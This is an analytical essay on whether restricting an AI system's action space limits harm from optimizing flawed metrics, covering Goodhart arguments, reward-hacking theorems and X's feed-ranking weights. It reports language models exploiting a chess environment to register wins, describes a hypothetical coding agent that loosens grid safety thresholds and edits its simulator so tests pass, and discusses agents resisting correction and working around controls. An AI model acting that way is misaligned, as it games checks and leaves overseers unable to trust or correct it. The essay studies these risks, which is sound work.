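# Narrow Action Spaces and the Limits on Harm from Metric-Maximizing Algorithms

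## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

Companies have handed many small decisions to software. Social media sites choose which posts appear at the top of a feed using a recommender, an algorithm that selects and orders items for a user from an existing pool. Trading firms run programs that buy and sell shares without a person approving each order. Advertisers use software to bid on each advertising slot just before a web page loads. Each of these systems is designed to maximize a number, which may be clicks or viewing time for the feed, and is profit for the trading program and sales per pound spent on advertising for the bidder.

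Some people who study AI risk argue that a powerful system that maximizes a slightly wrong metric will cause a disaster. Feeds, trading programs and bidding software have become evidence in this dispute because they have maximized rough metrics for years, and nothing that most people would call a catastrophe has followed. One explanation is that each could do only one kind of thing, such as ranking posts, placing trades or setting bids. If so, it is unclear whether their record is reassuring about newer AI systems, which can write text, run code and use online services.

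No single work appears to set out the whole dispute, so the four steps below reconstruct it from separate debates about recommenders, corporations and AI risk in general.

### The Goodhart argument

A proxy is the number a system pursues in place of what its designers or society want. Someone who wants to be healthy and counts steps is using a proxy. The philosopher Neth gives other examples in *Against Proxy Optimization*, such as test scores for education and GDP for welfare. A metric maximizer is a system that chooses whatever scores highest on a given number, without separately judging whether the result is good. For example, a route planner set to minimize driving time sends cars down a narrow street past a school if that saves a minute.

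Goodhart's law is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking what it stands for once someone pursues it hard. Neth illustrates it with a university department that measures its research by the number of papers it publishes. At first the target helps, because people finish more work. But their time is limited, and the count does not measure whether a paper is original or important. The department ends up publishing many variations of the same paper, so the count keeps rising while the research gets worse.

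The first step of the dispute extends this pattern to capable AI. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) gives a full recent version, which starts from two gaps. First, developers cannot write everything they want as a formula, so the written objective leaves things out. Second, training yields a model that only approximates the written objective, because the model has limited capacity, the data are finite and training stops short of the best solution. These gaps may do little harm under light optimization. Under strong optimization, meaning a harder and better-equipped search for high scores, several outcomes are possible, and in the worst of them each further gain on the proxy produces worse results on the real goal. Nobody can tell in advance where gains will start to do harm, because that would take the formula for the real goal that developers lack. Maier and colleagues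 call the harmful outcome a plausible default for general-purpose AI under continued optimization, which is a judgment about likelihood rather than a proof.

The argument relies on agency to get from a worsening result to a disaster. A system that plans and acts over many steps does better at almost any goal if it stays switched on, holds more resources and avoids correction. Maier and colleagues therefore expect humans to lose control when a flawed proxy, strong optimization and agency come together. A shorter version of the argument, that any capable system maximizing a flawed proxy ends in disaster, leaves out agency and is more vulnerable to the objections that follow.

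### The objection from existing algorithms

In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Vendrov and Nixon describe the Facebook news feed, the YouTube homepage, Netflix and Twitter as systems built to raise clicks, time spent and daily active users. They consider these metrics only weakly related to what users care about. They call the effort behind the systems one of the most powerful optimization processes in the world, with thousands of engineers and a significant fraction of global computing power. A sceptic can point out that, on this description, flawed metrics and powerful optimization, two of the ingredients for catastrophe, have already been combined on a large scale without ending the world.

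The closest published version of the objection is in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022), which substitutes "corporation" for "AI system" in the standard argument that AI poses an existential risk. The premises become that corporations pursue goals, that those goals differ from humanity's, and that corporations can do far more than any individual. Its conclusion becomes that corporations will take control of the future from humans. Grace grants that the substituted argument identifies real problems with corporations, but she notes that people do not generally regard those problems as fatal to humanity. Either the reasoning is flawed, or corporations have some protective feature that the argument omits.

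Grace anticipates the likely candidates for such a feature: corporations consist of people who can rein them in, they are not smart enough, or they are not coherent enough. She responds that anyone who relies on one of these reasons has to add it to the original argument, so that others can check whether AI systems lack the feature. Similarly, a defender of the Goodhart argument has to name whatever kept feeds and trading programs from causing a catastrophe.

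The objection depends only on there having been no catastrophe. A person can accept that feeds have made many users unhappy, or that trading programs have lost huge sums in minutes, and still hold that the harm would have been far worse if the Goodhart argument were right.

### The reply, and the answer to it

The defender replies that the algorithms could do very little. An action space is the set of outputs a system can produce, such as orderings of posts, buy orders or bids. It is narrow if every output is of one fixed kind. A narrow action space can still be large. The host of a dinner with ten guests and ten chairs has 3,628,800 possible seating plans, but all of them only determine where the guests sit.

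A system's reach is the set of outcomes in the world that its actions can bring about, directly or through other people and machines. The host only assigns chairs, but two guests seated together may quarrel, fall in love or start a business. A system with a narrow action space can therefore have a wide reach when people respond to its outputs, which is the main reason the reply is hard to judge.

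A chess example from Maier and colleagues shows what a wider action space makes possible. Researchers told advanced language models, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, to win against a chess engine. When the models inferred that they could not beat the engine by legal play, they often exploited flaws in the software environment to register a win. A conventional chess program that can only output legal moves cannot do this, however well it plays, even if its designers gave little thought to cheating.

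The language models in that example are close to general agents, which in this dispute means AI systems that pursue goals over many steps with open-ended means such as writing text, running code and using online services. For instance, an assistant told to sell a used car might write the advertisement, post it on several sites, answer buyers and change the price when nobody calls. According to the reply, the Goodhart argument was always about such systems, and the good record of feed rankers is irrelevant to them.

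The fourth step turns the reply into an argument for limiting actions. If a narrow action space kept metric maximizers harmless enough, then developers know at least one way to make a badly aimed system tolerable. This approach is called containment, which means keeping a system's harm small by limiting what it can do, whatever it is trying to do. A stair gate contains a toddler in this sense, without changing where the toddler wants to go. Maier and colleagues instead recommend limiting how hard developers optimize a system, by stopping training early or capping the model's capacity. They argue that sufficiently capable agents will work around controls on their autonomy.

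Both sides rely on the fact that these algorithms have narrow outputs. Defenders of the Goodhart argument who cite this fact concede that strong optimization of a flawed proxy is not enough for disaster. Sceptics cite it in favour of containment, and so concede that the algorithms were safe because their outputs were limited. The algorithms' record is therefore not evidence that a system without such a limit would be safe.

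### Three claims inside the reply

The reply contains three claims, and evidence can support one of them while undermining another:

- the harm from these algorithms was bounded;
- narrow outputs bounded it, and not moderation, whether by the algorithms themselves or by the people around them;
- general agents differ from these algorithms in the respect that matters.

"Bounded" can mean that harm has been limited so far or that it cannot exceed some ceiling. A driver with no accidents in ten years is an example of the first sense, and a car that cannot exceed 20 kilometres an hour is an example of the second. History can show that past harm was limited, but the case for containment needs a ceiling, or at least a reason to expect one. The size of the harm also depends on what is counted. Vendrov and Nixon estimate that people spend roughly 2.4 billion hours a day on Facebook, YouTube and Netflix,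 or 100 million person-years every year. Supposing that a better-aimed recommender would improve that time by 1 percent, they calculate a loss of one million years of healthy life annually. The 1 percent is a guess, and they say the true figure could be a hundred times higher or lower, but the calculation shows how a harm too slight for any one user to notice could be very large in total. Harm that works by changing people is even harder to count. Maier and colleagues treat the recommender as the standard case of a model that alters the behaviour it learns from, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell has made a stronger claim about feeds reshaping their users.

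Several other explanations compete with the claim about causes. One is that outside checks limit the harm. An outside check is a rule, person or mechanism outside the algorithm that blocks, reverses or stops its actions, as when a bank cancels a suspicious card payment. Social media companies employ content moderators, stock exchanges halt trading, and managers change a metric when its results embarrass them. Neth describes a deliberate version, in which people let a system maximize a proxy until they notice things getting worse and then switch it off. He adds that this works only if they can detect the decline, which is often hard when the effects arrive late or have other causes. He also suggests that a proxy may do less than its full damage because the optimizer does not control enough of the world. That resembles the explanation from narrow outputs, except that nobody designed this limit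 and it may not last.

Weak optimization is another possible explanation for the limited harm from feeds, and the example of corporations makes it hard to dismiss. Corporations can hire, borrow, build, sue and lobby, so a narrow action space cannot be what has kept them from destroying the world. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, points instead to weak optimization, since people can often see a better strategy for a corporation's own goals than the one it is following. If corporations do limited harm because they pursue their goals poorly, the same may be partly true of feeds, whatever their outputs.

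Real systems seldom vary in one way at a time, which makes the causes hard to separate. Grace imagines a series of thermostats to show degrees of goal-directedness. The plainest one switches the heating, a better one also controls the windows, and the most extreme keeps the room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, buying research, influencing the culture and building a mining empire. The action space also grows along the series, so someone who saw only the two ends could not tell whether the mining empire came from stronger pursuit of the goal or a wider choice of means. A fair test needs cases where these causes vary separately, such as a system with narrow outputs whose outside checks failed.

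### Opposite lessons from recommenders

People who looked at the same systems already disagree about whether general agents differ in the respect that matters. Vendrov and Nixon believe researchers can learn a great deal from recommenders. They argue that aligning a feed with its users' considered wishes raises many of the same technical problems as aligning a future general AI, including learning from human feedback and resisting manipulation by adversaries. Because companies deploy feeds at such scale, researchers would find out quickly which ideas fail. They guess that solving the problem for recommenders would solve between 1 and 10 percent of the larger one. They also see a danger that a public that comes to trust well-behaved recommenders might hand more decisions to AI, and that the methods behind that trust might stop working in more capable systems.

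Vendrov and Nixon wrote that recommenders damage relationships, reduce cognitive capacity and radicalize people politically. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah doubted both these harms and the lesson drawn from them. He followed the four links they gave and found two news articles, a paper on what users believe about Facebook's algorithm, and a paper on phones and cognitive capacity that did not single out recommenders. He was not convinced that there was a major problem, or that there wasn't one. In October 2021 Vendrov and Nixon added a note accepting that the evidence for concrete harm was "quite weak and speculative", but maintaining that their main argument did not depend on it. Weak evidence of harm does not establish that the harm was bounded, which would take evidence that it was small.

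Shah held that alignment is about systems that act deliberately and plan in situations they have not met before. He thought recommenders do not do this, so work on them should carry over very little to alignment. One co-author called this the real crux and replied that some recommenders learn by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, and can carry out complex and novel sequences of actions towards an objective. Shah answered that most systems trained this way look more like machines for repeating what worked before, though some of the largest game-playing programs may be exceptions.

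Neither of them mentioned the action space. Shah pointed to a difference in how a system chooses its outputs, whereas in the reply in the four-step dispute, the difference is which outputs the system can choose from. The two accounts lead to different predictions. If the risk depends on planning, a feed ranker that gained the power to send messages and spend money would remain fairly safe so long as it only repeated past successes, and a capable planner confined to ordering posts might still be dangerous. If the risk depends on the action space, the confined planner is the safer of the two.

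## How the set of possible actions limits the damage

The case for confining a system to one kind of output starts from the fact that the system can do no more harm than the worst outcome available to it. This limit holds regardless of how the system chooses or what it pursues. Using it requires knowing how bad the available outcomes can get, which is hard for systems that act on people.

### The basic bound

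Suppose a system chooses one action from a set, and each action leads to an outcome with a true value, meaning its worth to people by whatever standard they would endorse on reflection. The system picks the action with the highest proxy score, regardless of the outcome's true value. The result cannot be worse than the worst outcome the available actions can produce. For example, a vending machine stocked only with crisps and water might leave a customer hungry, but it cannot scald anyone with a hot drink.

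In symbols, let V(a) stand for the true value of what follows from action a, and let a* be the action with the highest proxy score. Then

V(a*) ≥ the lowest V(a) among all available actions.

The loss is the value of the best available action minus the value of the chosen one, so it is at most the gap between the best and worst available actions. If luck affects the outcome, an action's value V(a) is an average, and a single run can fall below it. A limit on the harm from any one run therefore has to use the worst possible outcome.

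The proxy does not appear on the right-hand side of the bound, so the bound holds for a good metric, a bad metric, a coin toss and a system that is trying to do damage. *Friend or Foe* (2025), a paper in economic theory, considers the last case, in which a designer takes advice from an AI that may want to help or to hurt, and must decide how much information and discretion to give it. A limit that holds for any objective appeals to people who doubt that anyone can write down the right one.

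The bound assumes that the system takes only the actions its designers listed, which many researchers doubt for powerful agents. Its right-hand side also uses the lowest value of any possible outcome, and a feed's outcomes include whatever readers do in response. A company could therefore list every output of its feed and still not know that lowest value.

### Why the number of actions is the wrong measure

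A feed that fills ten ordered slots from 100 posts can produce about 6.3 × 10^19 different lists (100 × 99 × … × 91). But each one is a list of ten existing posts, and choosing among them can't write a new post, send an email or move money. A control panel with two buttons, one of which opens the floodgates above a town, offers far fewer actions, but its worst possible outcome is far worse.

Experiments also give little reason to think that a short list of actions prevents harm. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained models on nine flawed proxies in four simulated environments, then scored them on the "true reward", the goal each proxy stood for. In an epidemic simulation, the models could only raise, lower or keep the current level of social restrictions, but each action affected the whole simulated population. When the proxy ignored the political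 cost of restrictions, larger models did worse on the true reward than smaller ones because they imposed restrictions before the public could see signs of infection. In an Atari game with eighteen actions, increasing model size did not lower the true reward under either of the two proxies tested, although longer training lowered it under one.

How bad the worst outcome can be depends more on what the available actions can cause than on how many there are. If the feed's pool grows from 100 harmless posts to 1,000 equally harmless ones, the number of possible lists rises to about 10^30, but the worst possible outcome stays roughly the same. Adding a single post that persuades readers to drink bleach makes it worse. Users supply the items in most recommenders' pools, so the worst possible outcome can get worse without any change to the algorithm.

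### From one action to the total

The basic bound covers one choice, but feeds and trading programs make millions. If the harms simply add up, the total is at most the worst harm one action can do to one person, multiplied by the number of people each action affects, the number of actions per second and the number of seconds until someone stops the system. One can subtract any harm that can be undone from this total.

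A faulty trading program that lost £50 on every order and sent 1,000 orders a second would lose £30 million in ten minutes. If an alarm stopped it after ten seconds, it would lose £500,000, or £100,000 if the exchange then cancelled four-fifths of the trades. The program's action space and the harm done by each order are the same in all three cases. In 2012, stock orders alone brought the trading firm Knight Capital close to failure.

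A feed can also cause a large total harm by slightly harming a vast number of people, as in Vendrov and Nixon's estimate of how much of people's lives recommenders waste. Nobody can give that time back, whereas an exchange can sometimes reverse a trade.

Total harm can grow faster than the number of actions. The thousandth sell order may do more damage than the first, because the earlier orders have already pushed the price down and frightened other traders. Multiplying the number of orders by the harm per order therefore gives a ceiling only if it uses the worst harm that any single order could do, including after all the others. A narrow action space mainly limits the harm per action, so other safeguards must limit speed, scale and duration.

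### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A recommender shows each reader one of three posts and maximizes the click rate, the share of readers who click. A post's true value is the good or harm it does, on an arbitrary scale.

| Post | Click rate | True value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | +3 |
| B | 0.08 | +1 |
| C | 0.12 | −2 |

The recommender picks C. Readers get −2 when they could have had +3, a loss of 5. This is the largest loss possible with these posts, because the click rate happens to rank them in exactly the wrong order.

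If the system can also write a post, it produces post D, which has a click rate of 0.20 and a true value of −40. It shows D, and the loss rises from 5 to 43. The metric is the same and the system optimizes it just as strongly, so the whole increase comes from the added action.

If D has a true value of +4, the system still shows it, so the loss is zero and readers are better off than with any existing post. If D is instead worth −40 but has a click rate of only 0.10, the worst available outcome becomes −40, but the system still shows C. Adding actions makes worse results possible but not inevitable, so anyone who predicts disaster from a wider action space needs a reason to think that the highest-scoring new actions will be bad.

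*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar view by modeling when a person should delegate decisions to an AI system. It proves that trusting an agent with every possible decision is rational only if its values are almost perfectly aligned with the person's. Delegating one type of decision can be worthwhile even when the values differ noticeably, because an agent with more options may encounter better opportunities than the person would. The extra options can also make things worse, for example through sophisticated manipulation. In the model, the person delegating has to estimate which effect is larger.

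### Things the system cannot touch

The example gives each post a single true value, but people care about many things at once, and a metric usually covers only some of them. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models this situation. In the model, people value several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually means lowering another. The designer gives an AI system a proxy that counts only some of the attributes, and the system improves the proxy step by step. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

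Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy leaves out is at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the system could lower one of those attributes slightly, use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy counts, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a recommender whose designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and limited resources keep the sum of their squares to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality. Suppose the proxy is the sum of those two and no attribute can fall below zero. True utility is highest when all four attributes equal 5, for a total of 20. The recommender instead drives diversity and well-being to zero and raises revenue and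 engagement quality to about 7.1 each, which gives a true utility of about 14.1.

In this case the floor keeps the loss modest. The second theorem shows that, for any level of utility, optimizing the proxy ends below that level if the floor of some uncounted attribute is low enough. The theorem also requires, roughly, that any change to the world, taken far enough, leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this condition holds, for example, when each further increase in an attribute brings less benefit relative to its cost, provided that each attribute adds its own separate amount to the total cost and the total benefit.

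A narrow action space can work like a higher floor, because it stops the system from depleting some of the things people value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider the extreme case, in which the system leaves every uncounted attribute unchanged, so every gain on the proxy is a real gain. This result assumes that the proxy matches how people value the counted attributes, which a raw count of clicks may not do. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also expect it to be difficult to keep the uncounted attributes unchanged when there are many of them and some are unknown.

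Narrow outputs do not guarantee that a system leaves everything else alone. The system in the paper's example only recommends content, but it still reduces diversity and well-being. A program that only dims the lights in one office comes closer to leaving everything else alone. What a system leaves untouched depends on how much its actions can affect, and its output format may reveal little about that.

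The same model shows why a calculation of harm should include how fast the system acts and how long it runs before people stop it. Suppose people inspect the world at regular intervals and can change the proxy or switch the system off. In the worst case, the system destroys a huge amount of something the proxy doesn't count for a tiny gain on the proxy, and the only safe policy is to switch it off at once and get nothing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also assume that the system wastes nothing, so it gives up an uncounted attribute only to get more of a counted one.

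They then prove that people can guarantee steady improvement if the proxy always counts the attributes people care about most at that moment, and if the world changes little enough between inspections for that choice of attributes to remain right. The world can change by at most the system's speed multiplied by the interval, so a system that works twice as fast needs inspections twice as often. The proof also assumes that the system leaves people able to make those inspections and act on them.

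### When a flawed metric is safe to pursue

A designer could try to find a metric that is incomplete but never rewards a worse choice over a better one. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, work out when such metrics exist. Their results concern policies, which are rules for what to do in each situation. They call a proxy metric hackable if one available policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true goal.

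With posts A, B and C, the click rate is hackable because it reverses every pair. Suppose the company instead counts complaints, and readers complain only about C. A metric that gives A and B a score of 1 and C a score of 0 is not hackable, because it never ranks a worse post above a better one, even though it scores A and B equally when A is better.

Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies in which at least two lead to different behaviour, some unhackable metric distinguishes between policies without ranking them exactly as the true goal does. A metric that differs from the true goal only by scoring some policies equally, as the complaint metric does with A and B, exists only under further conditions. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the company's actual metric is unhackable. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean any combination of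 an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. The robot has the same eight possible cleaning plans whichever metric is used, but a metric that counts the attic and the bedroom is safe, while one that counts only the attic is not. The second metric gives the robot a higher score for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer.

Even this protection disappears when the recommender can choose posts at random. In the complaint metric example, a policy that shows A nine times out of ten and C once has an average true value of 2.5 and an average score of 0.9. A policy that always shows B has a true value of 1 and a score of 1, so the metric ranks the worse policy higher.

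Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, a metric that ranks any policy above another is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true goal does. A narrow action space does not make this set finite, because a system can choose among even three posts with infinitely many different sets of probabilities. The result for finite sets of policies applies if the system uses no randomness and faces finitely many situations.

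Whether a metric can be hacked also doesn't determine how much harm results. The lottery over A, B and C, for instance, introduces no outcome worse than −2. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict, since it counts even a tiny reversal, and that a hackable metric may never lead to hacking in practice. The definition still gives a clear reason to favour fewer policies, because removing some can eliminate a reversal but never create one. Adding post D could create a reversal under the complaint metric, for instance if D deceives readers so well that nobody complains. Skalse and colleagues conclude that to prevent reward hacking, developers must limit the available policies, control how hard they optimize, or stop optimizing a reward altogether.

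### Catastrophe and the value of choosing at random

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask when optimization produces a result worse than having no capable system. Their agent knows how its environment works and maximizes a fixed proxy that scores only outcomes, not the actions that led to them.

They define catastrophe using two baselines. One is an uninformed policy, such as an untrained neural network running a humanoid robot, which will probably fall over and lie there. The other is a superintelligent robot that maximizes an arbitrary goal and may rearrange the world beyond recognition. They assume that maximizing the arbitrary goal gives much worse results than the uninformed policy, and call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the two.

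Their first theorem sets a minimum on how much information about people's preferences the proxy must contain for the agent to stay above the threshold:

bits of information ≥ (1/p) × d.

Here p measures how reliably a capable agent could bring about a specific outcome if it tried, averaged over possible environments, for whichever outcome is easiest to achieve. The quantity d measures how far the safety threshold is above the arbitrary-goal baseline, after adjusting for variation in that baseline. If the threshold is 0.5 and the adjusted baseline is 0.01, d is about 2.3 bits. The designer must then supply at least about 23 bits if p is one in ten, or about 2.3 million bits if p is one in a million.

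The factor 1/p arises because the agent may be unable to reach a given safe target. The designer therefore has to supply a long contingency plan, with a second target, a third, and so on. For an agent that writes software, Marklund and colleagues suppose that describing a single outcome might take terabytes and that the plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. They conclude that no designer could supply that much information.

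This result relies on strong assumptions. It assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so that learning one gives no information about another, and that these values are unrelated to which outcomes the agent can attain. Real preferences are more regular, since somebody who dislikes one flood will dislike the next. A second theorem lets the agent generalize perfectly within known groups of similar outcomes, but not at all between groups, and the required information may still be enormous. The designer also fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues leave open what happens when people keep correcting the proxy, as companies do with feeds.

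The theorem does not treat narrow action spaces separately, but its definitions suggest why they might help. A program that can only order ten posts produces an odd list whether it is given an arbitrary goal or left untrained. If readers respond similarly to both lists, the baselines lie close together, d is near zero and the theorem requires almost no information. The factor 1/p does not help, because removing options can only make a given outcome harder to bring about. The reassurance depends on how readers respond. If a few orderings could start riots, a program that searched for them would produce far worse results than one that chose at random.

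Marklund and colleagues give an example of how the two baselines can differ when an agent has more kinds of action. They imagine a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid and earns reward for few outages and for passing simulation tests. Many outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass, leaving the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout. An agent acting at random would struggle even to get a code change accepted. A scheduling program that only assigned repair crews could send them to the wrong places, but it could not change the thresholds or the simulator.

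### Limiting the pressure instead of the list

The third theorem, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law, is more encouraging. They start with the set of best uninformed policies, the ones a designer would choose before knowing anything about the environment. The agent at first chooses evenly among these policies. It may then favour those that score well on the proxy, but it incurs a penalty that grows as its choices move away from the even starting point. A number they call optimization pressure sets how much weight the proxy gets relative to the penalty.

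They prove that, given any information about people's preferences, however little, some proxy at some level of pressure produces better results on average than the uninformed baseline. The only condition is that the starting policies sometimes differ in how good they really are.

This theorem limits how hard the agent optimizes, whereas a narrow action space limits what it can choose. The invented posts show how the effects of these limits can differ. Suppose the designer cannot tell A, B and C apart in advance, so all three count as equally good uninformed choices. A random choice has an average true value of 0.67. With the click rate as the proxy and a pressure of 10 in Marklund and colleagues' formula, the average falls to 0.07, and it approaches −2 as the pressure grows without limit. The best pressure for this metric is zero, because the metric ranks the posts backwards. The theorem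 guarantees that some metric would do better, but that is of little help to a company that has only the click rate.

Adding post D, with a true value of −40, lowers the average true value of a random choice among the four posts to −9.5, and any pressure towards clicks lowers it further. Removing D limits the loss at every level of pressure. Low pressure is the better safeguard when the terrible options are rare and take skill to find. If D were one of a million possible posts and the rest were harmless, a random choice would almost never hit it, while a strong optimizer would find it. Marklund and colleagues have this situation in mind, because in their model the danger comes from the optimizer's competence.

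Their formula also contains a restricted list. The penalty is infinite for any policy outside the starting set, so the agent never uses one, however high the pressure. The basic bound then applies to that set, and the agent can do no worse than the worst policy in it. But policies belong to the set because they are good bets before anyone knows the details. Engineers let a feed order posts because that is its job, which is no evidence that a random ordering is safe. Goldilocks' Law therefore supports limiting capable systems in general, but it does not establish that a short list of output types is enough.

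Both kinds of limit also reduce the value an algorithm can produce. Marklund and colleagues make this point about constraining an agent's capabilities, and they regard reducing the risk without losing that value as an open problem. A company that forbids its recommender to write posts avoids the version of D worth −40 but also gives up the version worth +4.

### Finer control and new kinds of action

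In 2022 Pan and colleagues changed an action space directly, in a traffic simulation where a trained program sets only the acceleration of a few cars among human-like drivers. They rounded each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a chosen step, as if the pedal had a fixed number of positions, and kept the model size the same. When they made the steps finer, the proxy score stayed about level and the true reward fell. Unlike in the example of post D, where the worse result brought more clicks, finer control did harm here with hardly any gain on the proxy.

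Other runs in the same simulator, with models of different sizes, show how much damage a single kind of action can do. The designers wanted short journeys, but the proxy measured average speed. Smaller models merged their cars onto a highway, which slowed the other traffic a little. Larger models stopped their cars before the merge, so the far more numerous cars on the highway never had to slow down. Average speed rose, but the stopped cars made the average journey longer.

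The rounding experiment bears on the dispute only indirectly. It covers one model size in one simulation, and the program controls only acceleration throughout, never gaining a new kind of action such as sending messages to other drivers, switching traffic lights or editing the speed records. Pan and colleagues also treat action resolution as one component of what they call optimization power, along with model size, training time and observation quality. That grouping suits a study of capability, but it merges narrow actions and weak optimization, two explanations for limited harm that need to be kept separate in this dispute.

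Researchers have since turned to agents with tools, which do add new kinds of action. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of cases, lists the agent's action space among the sources of reward hacking, along with features of the environment and how the agent receives its observations. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) describes how an agent that can call search engines and databases influences the information that later determines its reward, which gives it new ways to score well without doing the task. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measures such exploits in language-model agents that use tools over many steps.

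Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, give a theoretical reason to expect trouble as an agent gains tools. Evaluators have to check whether the agent uses each tool correctly and how pairs of tools work together, such as whether one tool's output is a suitable input for the other. If every pair interacts, ten tools create at least 55 things to check and 100 tools create at least 5,050. A team that could check five things per tool would cover about 91 percent of the minimum with ten tools and 10 percent with 100. Wang and Huang prove that the covered share falls towards zero as the number of tools grows, if the evaluation budget grows more slowly than the square of that number.

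They assume that the number of things to check grows rapidly, but do not measure this in real agents. They also claim that the agent's distortion of effort, its neglect of whatever nobody checks, grows with the unchecked share of its behaviour, but the earlier proposition they cite proves only that some distortion exists. The unchecked share is also a poor guide to the size of the harm, since one unchecked bank transfer may matter more than a hundred unchecked details of formatting.

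## Recommenders: what choosing the order of posts can do

A feed ranker only outputs a list of posts, so it is a good first test of whether narrow outputs keep harm small. X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code behind "For You", its default feed. Researchers have measured whether people's opinions change when they start or stop using the feed.

### How a ranker makes its list

When a user opens X, the system first gathers a few thousand candidate posts. xAI's *X Algorithm*, the company's description of the code, says these come from accounts the user follows and from a search through posts from the rest of the platform. Meta's *Ranking and content* describes a similar first step for Facebook, where the system collects recent posts from a user's friends, Pages and Groups and leaves out any that moderation has flagged.

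A model then predicts how the user would react to each candidate. X's model makes about sixty predictions per post, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a guide to the August 2026 code by a blogger who read it with AI assistance. The predictions include the chances that the user will like the post, reply to it, copy its link, mute its author or report it. The model also predicts how many seconds the user will spend looking at the post.

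The ranker combines these predictions into one score:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Each p is a prediction of one reaction, usually its probability, and each w is the weight the company has set for that reaction. Reactions the company wants have positive weights, and reactions such as reports have negative ones.

Next, the system adjusts the scores. It multiplies by 0.75 the score of any post from an account the user doesn't follow. If one author has several posts among the candidates, the second keeps 62.5 percent of its score and later ones keep less. The system can also lift one little-seen post from a small account. It then sorts the posts and keeps the top 50. Visibility rules can put a post behind a warning or remove it, and the user gets 35 posts.

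Outsiders cannot check every part of this process. Kumari reports in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that X withheld the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules. X said that publishing them would help spammers and others get around those rules.

### Two posts ranked by X's weights

Social Media Today, relaying an analysis by the Business Insider reporter Truman Dickerson, lists the main weights in the August 2026 code. A like has a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, a follow 4, a reply 5 and a copied link 20. The negative weights are −31 for a block, −43 for a tap on "not interested", −59 for a mute and −234 for a report.

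Suppose the candidates for one reader are a soup recipe and a post that calls the town's cyclists a menace. The probabilities below are invented, and the example uses only four of the sixty predictions.

| Reaction | Weight | Recipe: chance | Recipe: points | Cyclists: chance | Cyclists: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
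| Copied link | 20 | 0.002 | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.04 |
| Report | −234 | 0 | 0 | 0.0002 | −0.05 |
| Score | | | 0.14 | | 0.30 |

The reader is five times as likely to like the recipe, but the ranker puts the cyclist post first because the reader is more likely to reply to it. The ranker has no information about whether the reply will be friendly. If the predicted chance of a report on the cyclist post rose from 2 in 10,000 to 10 in 10,000, its score would fall to about 0.12 and the recipe would come first.

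Other settings can also reverse the order. If the cyclist post comes from a stranger, its score drops to about 0.23. X also raises the weight on replies from 5 to 20 for some original posts when the reader and the author follow each other. If the recipe qualifies, its score rises to 0.29 and it goes to the top. The earlier weights favoured the cyclist post more strongly. *Engagement Weight Calculator*, a guide to the 2023 release, lists a weight of 13.5 for a reply and 0.5 for a like. With those weights, likes and replies alone would have given the cyclist post a score of 0.82 and the recipe about 0.19.

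The formula multiplies each of these weights by the predicted chance that this reader will react in a certain way. It does not count the likes or reports a post has already received, so many people were wrong to divide 234 by 0.5 and conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. The weight for reports has to be large to make any difference, because reports are so rare that the model's predictions for them are tiny.

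A post's audience also does not necessarily grow in proportion to its score. Twitter's 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan warns that their audience could have grown by less or more than that, because the effect depends on how users respond and how the algorithm then learns from those responses.

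The score is a proxy, since no term in it measures whether the reader is better off for having seen the post. The negative weights partly remedy this by letting readers push away what they dislike. In 2023, Narayanan welcomed these weights and Twitter's decision to leave out the time a user spends on a post. He thought that rewarding this time would favour trashy posts that people can't help staring at. The August 2026 code does reward that time, at 0.004 points per predicted second. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) traces the preference for engagement to platforms' reliance on advertising money and their practice of rewarding product teams for short-term gains in usage.

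### What the ranker cannot do

The ranker cannot write a post, send a message or spend money. It cannot show a false cure for cancer unless someone has posted one, and it cannot argue with a reader who scrolls past or pay that reader to stay.

A platform's other programs can do some of these things. X's *The Algorithm*, which covers an older version of the code, describes a separate service that chooses posts to send as phone notifications and predicts whether the user will open them. That service can interrupt someone who has closed the app. It still picks from existing posts, but what "the recommender" can do depends on whether this service counts as part of it.

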